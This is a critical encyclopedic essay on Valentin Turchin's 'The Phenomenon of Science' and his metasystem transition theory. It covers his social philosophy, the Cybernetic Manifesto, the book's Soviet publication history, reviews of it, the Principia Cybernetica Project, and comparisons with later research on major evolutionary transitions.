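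Turchin's discussion of individual influence shows a similar weakness in the fourth step. He argues that one person among three billion can affect history. The law of large numbers, he says, makes individual actions cancel out only if people act independently, and they do not. In a strongly connected system, small differences grow. A blacksmith lacks a nail, so a horse loses its shoe and goes lame, the commander dies and the army flees. Turchin concludes that we should treat every situation as if it were a crisis in which our action might be decisive. But the missing nail had a lasting effect without being constructive, and so does the extermination of a species, so a person who only wants to leave a mark can do it by destroying something. Turchin needs a reason to prefer construction other than an interest in lasting.

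Turchin also says that we can largely deduce traditional values from his principle, and that we should discard any that conflict with it as ruthlessly as we suppress animal instincts. He does not carry out the deduction, which would be difficult for values such as the duty to care for a dying person who will never create anything again.

### Citizens and cells

Turchin describes two mistaken views of the relation between the individual and society. One is individualism, which treats society as a way for people to coexist peacefully and benefit personally. He thinks this view leaves life without a higher meaning, and that individualist societies have so far depended on religions that are hostile to individualism. As religion declines, he argues, people become cynical and turn to totalitarianism in protest.

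Turchin considers totalitarianism dangerous because it satisfies a real need to belong to something larger. In return, it imposes prohibitions that people cannot break even in their own minds. A scientist loses his curiosity when he approaches certain subjects, and a man who would die for his country trembles before its leader. Since such a state suppresses the individual creativity on which development depends, Turchin expects it to decay. Its subjects come to want only to be left alone, so totalitarianism in turn produces individualism.

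Turchin's portrait of the totalitarian citizen is sharp and convincing. The cycle is less convincing, because he gives no historical case of individualism by itself producing a totalitarian state and does not consider why many individualist societies have avoided totalitarianism.

Turchin wants people to integrate deliberately while keeping their creative freedom, and he argues by analogy with biology that they can. Cells that join to form an organism continue to exchange matter with their surroundings and to divide, and these functions keep the organism alive. Turchin sees free creative action as the corresponding function of a human being, so he thinks an integrated society should preserve it.

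This contradicts chapter 3, where Turchin says that integrated subsystems specialize and "lose their capability for other types of activity". Later biology supports chapter 3. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared free-living single cells with the cells of animals and land plants. The cells inside organisms had fewer types of internal part, as one would expect if the organism had taken over some of their work. Most of them also give up reproduction, one of the two functions Turchin says cells keep. Gao, Park and colleagues explain in *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* (2021) that in complex animals, whole lines of body cells can no longer take a direct part in producing offspring. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a major evolutionary transition by the loss of independent replication. Body cells may still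 divide, but only when the organism's controls allow it, and a cell that escapes those controls can start a tumour. If creative freedom is to people what reproduction is to cells, the analogy suggests that only a few people would keep it.

A later note by Turchin on Principia Cybernetica Web suggests a reply. He describes army officers as specialized soldiers, the same human beings as the others but with special training. People can learn a role without losing their other abilities, and they can leave it. But the case for freedom then depends on how people differ from cells.

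His better argument is that a society that suppresses creativity will stop developing, so one that wants to develop has a reason to protect it. This still does not protect everyone, since a state might get all the new ideas it needs from a small privileged group. Heylighen and Campbell describe a conflict that Turchin's analogy leaves out. The sterile castes of social insects have no offspring of their own to favour, but human beings do. Principia Cybernetica Web's summary of their paper concludes that what is best for an organization continually conflicts with what is best for its members.

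### Merged minds and evolutionary dead ends

Turchin has no doubt that people will one day exchange information directly between their nervous systems, perhaps fairly soon. He assumes that some higher system would then have to control the combined network. People might keep their present consciousness and experience this system as something alien above them, or their minds might merge into a "Supreme Soul". Turchin finds a merger more probable and more attractive, but explains only why it is attractive. The merged consciousness could in principle live as long as humanity does, so nobody would have to die before seeing their plans realized. In a 1981 passage that Heylighen and Campbell quote, he repeated the idea using Emerson's word "Over-Soul".

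The merger is hard to reconcile with Turchin's argument, made just before it, that the free creative acts of individuals must remain the foundation of any integrated society. If individuals merge into one consciousness, it is unclear who would perform those acts. The merger also would not help anyone who had already died. Turchin asks whether the future consciousness might bring back individual people, and answers that nothing we know suggests it. He adds that people, like the apes they came from, are "not worth resurrection".

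Turchin worries more about what people will want. People can already manipulate one another's desires, and a detailed understanding of the brain would make this much easier. Humanity might settle into a perfectly stable society whose members feel happy, like those in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley, and stop developing for good. He compares such a society to a gigantic clock whose parts wear out and get replaced while the mechanism stays the same.

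Turchin suggests two safeguards. First, no level of control should be final, so a new metasystem transition must always remain possible, however large the system. Second, people should preserve as many variants as they can, even in miniature, and avoid permanently closing off any possibility. If evolution is wandering through a labyrinth, they should mark the junctions so that they can go back. Historical records partly serve this purpose, but Turchin suspects that written traces are not enough and suggests trying several solutions to every social problem in parallel.

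It is hard to see who could enforce the rule against final control, because any body strong enough to do so would itself be the highest level of control. Turchin asks whether the present generation should try to perpetuate its feeling that development is necessary, and how. If it succeeded, it would permanently fix one desire in its descendants, which is the kind of thing the rule is meant to prevent. Keeping variants alive is more practical, and that aim also counts against merging all of humanity into one mind, since a single mistake could then affect everyone.

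Turchin acknowledges that all this is uncertain. Arthropods appear to have reached an evolutionary dead end, and humans may have too. Humans may be unsuitable for further integration, or life on Earth may have taken a wrong course from the beginning, leaving other forms of life to go further. He also says that consciousness and will remain a riddle, and that we do not yet know how to ask the right questions about them. That admission undercuts his confidence that a merger of minds is the more probable outcome.

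### The Manifesto of 1989

In October 1989, Turchin and Joslyn restated these ideas in 21 short sections as Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. It predicts that integration will proceed in "width", as existing cultures grow into a world society with a world government, and in "depth", as some people connect their nervous systems and form "human super-beings". The term "super-being" therefore no longer refers only to society as a whole. The Manifesto repeats the argument from cells almost word for word.

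The Manifesto differs from the book mainly on death. In the book, individuals survive only in what they create. The Manifesto calls this "creative immortality" and adds "cybernetic immortality", in which the person survives as well. It treats a human being as a form of organization that could outlast the material it is made of. Natural selection required old bodies to die so that new ones could be tested, but culture now develops through human brains, so Turchin and Joslyn call the loss of a brain in death an "evolutionary absurdity". Yet new generations also help to replace old ideas, and a society of immortals might be more likely to become the unchanging, clock-like society that Turchin feared. The Manifesto's answer is that immortal persons would go on changing, as genes have changed over the history of life. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a 1993 Principia Cybernetica restatement written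 with Heylighen, describes possible hybrids of brain and computer and leaves open whether the result would be individual beings or a society of them.

Turchin and Joslyn insist that integration be a free choice, and think that probably only a small part of humanity will choose it. This would preserve more variety than a universal merger. But they predict that the integrated part will control the universe and that everyone else, whom they call "human plankton", will be unable to compete. Refusing would therefore mean giving up any say in the future, which puts considerable pressure on a supposedly free choice. Turchin and Joslyn do not explain what would protect people who refuse from the beings in control.

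## Publication, reviews and later use

Turchin developed the book in the Soviet Union during the 1960s, but no Russian edition appeared for more than twenty years. According to his preface, he first used the metasystem transition to analyse the sign systems of science, and then found that it also fitted the evolution of life. The book presents these ideas in reverse order, from cells to science.

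### From Soviet manuscript to web edition

The manuscript dates from 1970, which some later accounts treat as a publication date. Joslyn writes in *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1990) that Turchin "authored" the book in 1970 and that it came out in English in 1977. Graham calls the 1977 edition the initial publication in the foreword, and Joslyn wrote in 1986 that the book had never appeared in the Soviet Union.

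Graham reports that a leading Soviet publishing house accepted the manuscript of "The Phenomenon of Science" and that its preliminary reviewers praised it. The publisher stopped work only after Turchin came under attack for reasons unrelated to the book. In 1968 he had signed letters against the persecution of dissidents and written an essay, "The Inertia of Fear", that circulated in samizdat, the underground copying of manuscripts. In September 1973 he defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against a campaign in the Soviet press. His institute denounced and demoted him, then dismissed him in July 1974, and other employers refused to hire him. Graham does not date the publisher's decision, but the attacks of 1973 and 1974 most likely prompted it.

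Graham also says that Turchin wrote the book before his political difficulties, which Graham dates from 1968. That is hard to reconcile with the 1970 date unless much of the text already existed, as it may have. Heylighen writes in *"The Phenomenon of Science", a book on MSTT*, Principia Cybernetica Web's introduction to the web edition, that the book took shape during the 1960s. He agrees with Graham that the publisher rejected it because of Turchin's politics. It is still a little surprising that the contents caused no trouble, given what chapter 14 says about totalitarianism. Soviet reviewers may have taken those pages to be about fascism, or Turchin may have added to them later.

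After the Russian manuscript reached the West, Columbia University Press published Brand Frentz's translation in 1977. When Graham signed the foreword that June, Turchin was still in the Soviet Union. The police had searched his apartment, his wife was supporting the family, and the government had refused him a visa to take up invitations from American universities. He left for New York later that year. According to Joslyn, he would almost certainly have been imprisoned if he had stayed. Nauka, the Academy of Sciences' publishing house, brought out the first Russian edition in 1993, and the Moscow publisher ETS brought out a second in 2000.

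The English edition went out of print. An Vranckx and Heylighen scanned it for Principia Cybernetica Web, where anyone can read it free, by chapter or as a single PDF. The scan garbled some exponents and subscripts, so readers need to check the formulas against the surrounding text.

### One word for a fish and a person

Turchin applies the Russian word *predstavlenie* to both fish and people. Graham lists its dictionary senses as "presentation, idea, notion, representation", and Frentz chose "representation". Graham thought it might have been better to keep the Russian word, but accepted Frentz's choice as probably the best for a wide readership.

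Using two English words instead of "representation" would have sounded more natural, but it would have hidden a philosophical commitment. Turchin holds that new properties emerge at each stage of evolution, yet he describes all the stages with one term. A reductionist can conclude that a mental image is just a more elaborate nerve state. An opponent can answer that the shared word refers to a shared function and leaves open what else a mental image may be. Joslyn applied the term more broadly in his review. He said that anything capable of a reflex can represent, and compared Turchin's sea animal to a thermostat with two "beliefs", hot enough and not hot enough. If even a thermostat has representations, then having them explains very little about the human mind. The explanation has to come from how a brain combines them, so the control of associating matters more to Turchin's argument than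 representation itself.

### What the reviewers thought

Graham had reason to be favourable because he was introducing the book, but he also explained what was new in it. Herbert Spencer, Friedrich Engels, Henri Bergson and many others had already proposed schemes of cosmic evolution. Graham thought Turchin's title was probably a deliberate echo of *The Phenomenon of Man*, by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Many of these writers relied on God or a special life force, both of which Turchin rejects. Others explained everything mechanically and left no room for new levels of organization.

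Graham thought the book was original in its heavy use of cybernetics and in its treatment of scientific concepts as objects that evolve by the same laws as molecules and organisms. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had expressed similar ideas, but Graham knew of nobody else who had fitted science so thoroughly into the evolution of nature. He expected some readers to object to this.

He also expected critics to ask whether the book explained "representation" and "metasystem transition" clearly enough. His own explanation of "metasystem transition" does not help much. He says that classical logic can describe attributes but not relations, so we need Hegel's dialectic to understand how a whole becomes more than its parts. But the concept does not require Hegel, because the predicates of modern logic, which Turchin introduces in chapter 6, can describe relations.

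Robert Colodny reviewed the book in a single page of *Philosophy of Science* in 1980, under the title *Valentin F. Turchin, The Phenomonon of Science* (the misspelling is the journal's). Joslyn's 1986 review was much longer and also covered Turchin's political book. Despite his objections, Joslyn called the two books "great works of systems science". He thought *The Phenomenon of Science* was perhaps the first grand evolutionary world view of the later twentieth century, and that few writers had stated the unifying idea of systems science so clearly or pursued it so far.

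Joslyn also tried to express the metasystem transition in set notation. He starts with a system of at least four subsystems. The transition sorts them into at least two groups, but fewer groups than subsystems, with each subsystem in exactly one group. Under the law of branching growth, the total number of subsystems in the groups then increases greatly. This describes a new layer of organization but leaves out control, so sorting four coins into two piles meets the conditions for the transition.

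The book has had few readers outside systems theory. PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists 21 citations for its combined entry on the book and Colodny's review, and 522 for *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the economist Herbert Simon also argued that complex systems evolve out of stable parts. The archive misses many citations in other fields, but the gap is very wide.

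Turchin's political book, *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview* (1981), got more attention from the press. It applied his theory of social integration to government. In Joslyn's description of the plan, everyone would belong to a group of about ten people who know each other well. Each group would choose one member by consensus to sit in a group at the next level, and could recall that person at any time. A world of five billion people would need about 9.7 levels (log 5,000,000,000 / log 10). At nine close relationships per level, the person at the top would have about 87. Joslyn says only that the most anyone could maintain is below 100, so 87 may be too many.

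Under Turchin's plan, nobody would vote for a politician they knew only from the media. This helps explain why critics in *The New Republic*, *Worldview* and the London *Times* concluded that he distrusted conventional politics or rejected pluralism. In *The Institutionalization of Values* (1982), Turchin replied that he was surprised to find his views classified as "nonliberal".

### The Principia Cybernetica Project

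Turchin and Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989, the year of their Manifesto, and Heylighen joined them in 1990. They wanted to build a complete philosophy on the metasystem transition, as a set of many short linked texts that people around the world could write and revise. The texts were to improve by variation and selection, as organisms do in the theory. The project did not complete this philosophy. Principia Cybernetica Web's page on the metasystem transition lists ten subtopics, four of which have no text, including the one on the transition as the "quantum of evolution".

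That phrase is also the title of the project's largest publication on the theory, a 1995 issue of the journal *World Futures*. Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen edited it and wrote or co-wrote five of its ten papers. Turchin's own contribution is a dialogue in which he answers an imaginary critic. Heylighen proposes a definition of the metasystem transition that differs in some respects from Turchin's. In their Web introduction to the issue, Heylighen and Joslyn admit that several basic questions remained open and that the contributors had not reached consensus on many topics. They also acknowledge that Powers and Campbell had worked out similar hierarchies in the 1970s, in parallel with Turchin.

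The theory is easiest to apply in computing, where people design the levels of control and can say exactly what each one does. Turchin and Joslyn give the example of a mechanical calculator, whose highest activity is arithmetic. In John von Neumann's design for a computer, a stored program controls the arithmetic. With Fortran, an early programming language, a translator produces the stored program from what the user writes. Robert Glück and Andrei Klimov's paper in the *World Futures* issue reviews work on programs that manipulate other programs, including Turchin's supercompiler.

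### Comparison with the "major transitions"

In the same year, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which became the standard work on how new levels of life arise. Their main criterion was a change in the way organisms store and transmit information. Many of their cases also involve a loss of independent replication, like that of body cells. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions, which hardly overlap with Turchin's six:

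| | Turchin | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry |
|---|---|---|
| **Cells and heredity** | None | Molecules in compartments; chromosomes; DNA and protein; cells with nuclei; sex |
| **Groups of cells or animals** | None | Multicellular organisms; colonies |
| **Behaviour and learning** | Movement; irritability; complex reflex; associating | None |
| **Human beings** | Thinking; culture | Human societies, with language |

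Only human society appears on both lists, and later biologists have questioned whether it belongs on the second. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), critics found that the original eight transitions lacked theoretical unity. The step from primate to human societies, for example, did not turn free-living individuals into parts of a higher-level individual. This criticism applies to Turchin's claim that society is a super-being, but not to his formula for culture, which requires only that a new activity control thinking.

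Maynard Smith and Szathmáry appear to have worked independently of Turchin. In *Evolutionary Transitions* (2000), Heylighen found that writers on such transitions came from separate traditions and hardly cited one another. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in an article that shares the main title of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, names Leo Buss, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, and Richard Michod as the pioneers of the field. The earliest of the works he cites, by Buss, came out ten years after Turchin's book.

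Heylighen thought Turchin had a single concept for all the transitions but little detailed biology, while the biologists had plenty of detail but no unifying concept. He supports the theory but openly acknowledges its largest gap, which is cooperation. Members of a group all benefit if everyone contributes, but a member that takes the benefits and contributes nothing does better still. Such free riders should spread and break up the group before it becomes a single unit. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria and could still compete with one another inside the cell. Animals usually inherit them only from the mother, and the egg destroys the few that arrive with the sperm. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that this keeps the mitochondria that replicate best from displacing those that are most useful to the cell.

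Turchin does not address how selfish units come to cooperate, a question central to the debates about sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, to which Graham had hoped the book would contribute. Heylighen and Campbell suggested that a new controller could solve the problem by restraining free riders. John Stewart independently reached a similar answer in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) and explained why a controller might appear, using the example of a farmer who weeds and spaces crops purely for his own benefit but thereby helps them grow and reproduce. The farmer also eats the crops, however, so a controller can make a group more productive and still exploit its members.

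### Recent work on human societies

Later use of Turchin's theory has come mostly from people close to Heylighen. Cadell Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, wrote from the Global Brain Institute at Heylighen's university in Brussels. He treats "metasystem" and "major transition" as names for the same thing and finds three such transitions in human history. Each combines a source of energy with a medium of information:

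- hunting and spoken language produced bands and tribes
- farming and writing produced chiefdoms and kingdoms
- fossil fuels and the printing press produced nation states

Last suggests that renewable energy and the internet may produce a fourth, global level. One of his own examples does not fit the pattern. He cites the Inca Empire as a large agricultural state, but the Incas kept their records on knotted cords and had no writing as it is usually understood. If he counted the cords as equivalent to writing, the medium would no longer distinguish one stage from the next so clearly. The number of stages is also partly a matter of choice. Heylighen had objected to another author's list of levels because one could always add households, neighbourhoods, cities and regions between the individual and the nation, and the same objection applies here.

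Most biologists who now ask whether societies are becoming organisms start from the work of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), which Szathmáry co-wrote, discusses the suggestion that humans are undergoing, or have already undergone, a transition in individuality. This is close to the question Turchin asked in chapters 4 and 14. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) traces the comparison between societies and organisms through Plato, Hobbes, Spencer, Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, but does not include Turchin among its examples. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), a study of networks in evolution, uses the list of transitions that Szathmáry revised in 2015.

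Turchin's son Peter, who studies history with mathematical models and large databases, has written on the same subject. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Peter Turchin (2025) asks why almost everyone now lives in a large state when all humans were foragers about 10,000 years ago. In his summary of the book, he calls the change a "Major Evolutionary Transition", a term from biology rather than from his father's work. He argues that competition between societies, above all war, favoured those that were larger and better at getting their members to cooperate. The same process produced oppression and inequality within them.

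Valentin Turchin's son, Peter, argues that societies cooperate internally because they have rivals. This supplies a cause that his father's account of social integration lacked, and Peter tests it against historical data. It also creates a difficulty for his father's forecast that humanity will integrate into one society, since on this theory that society would have no rival to keep it together.
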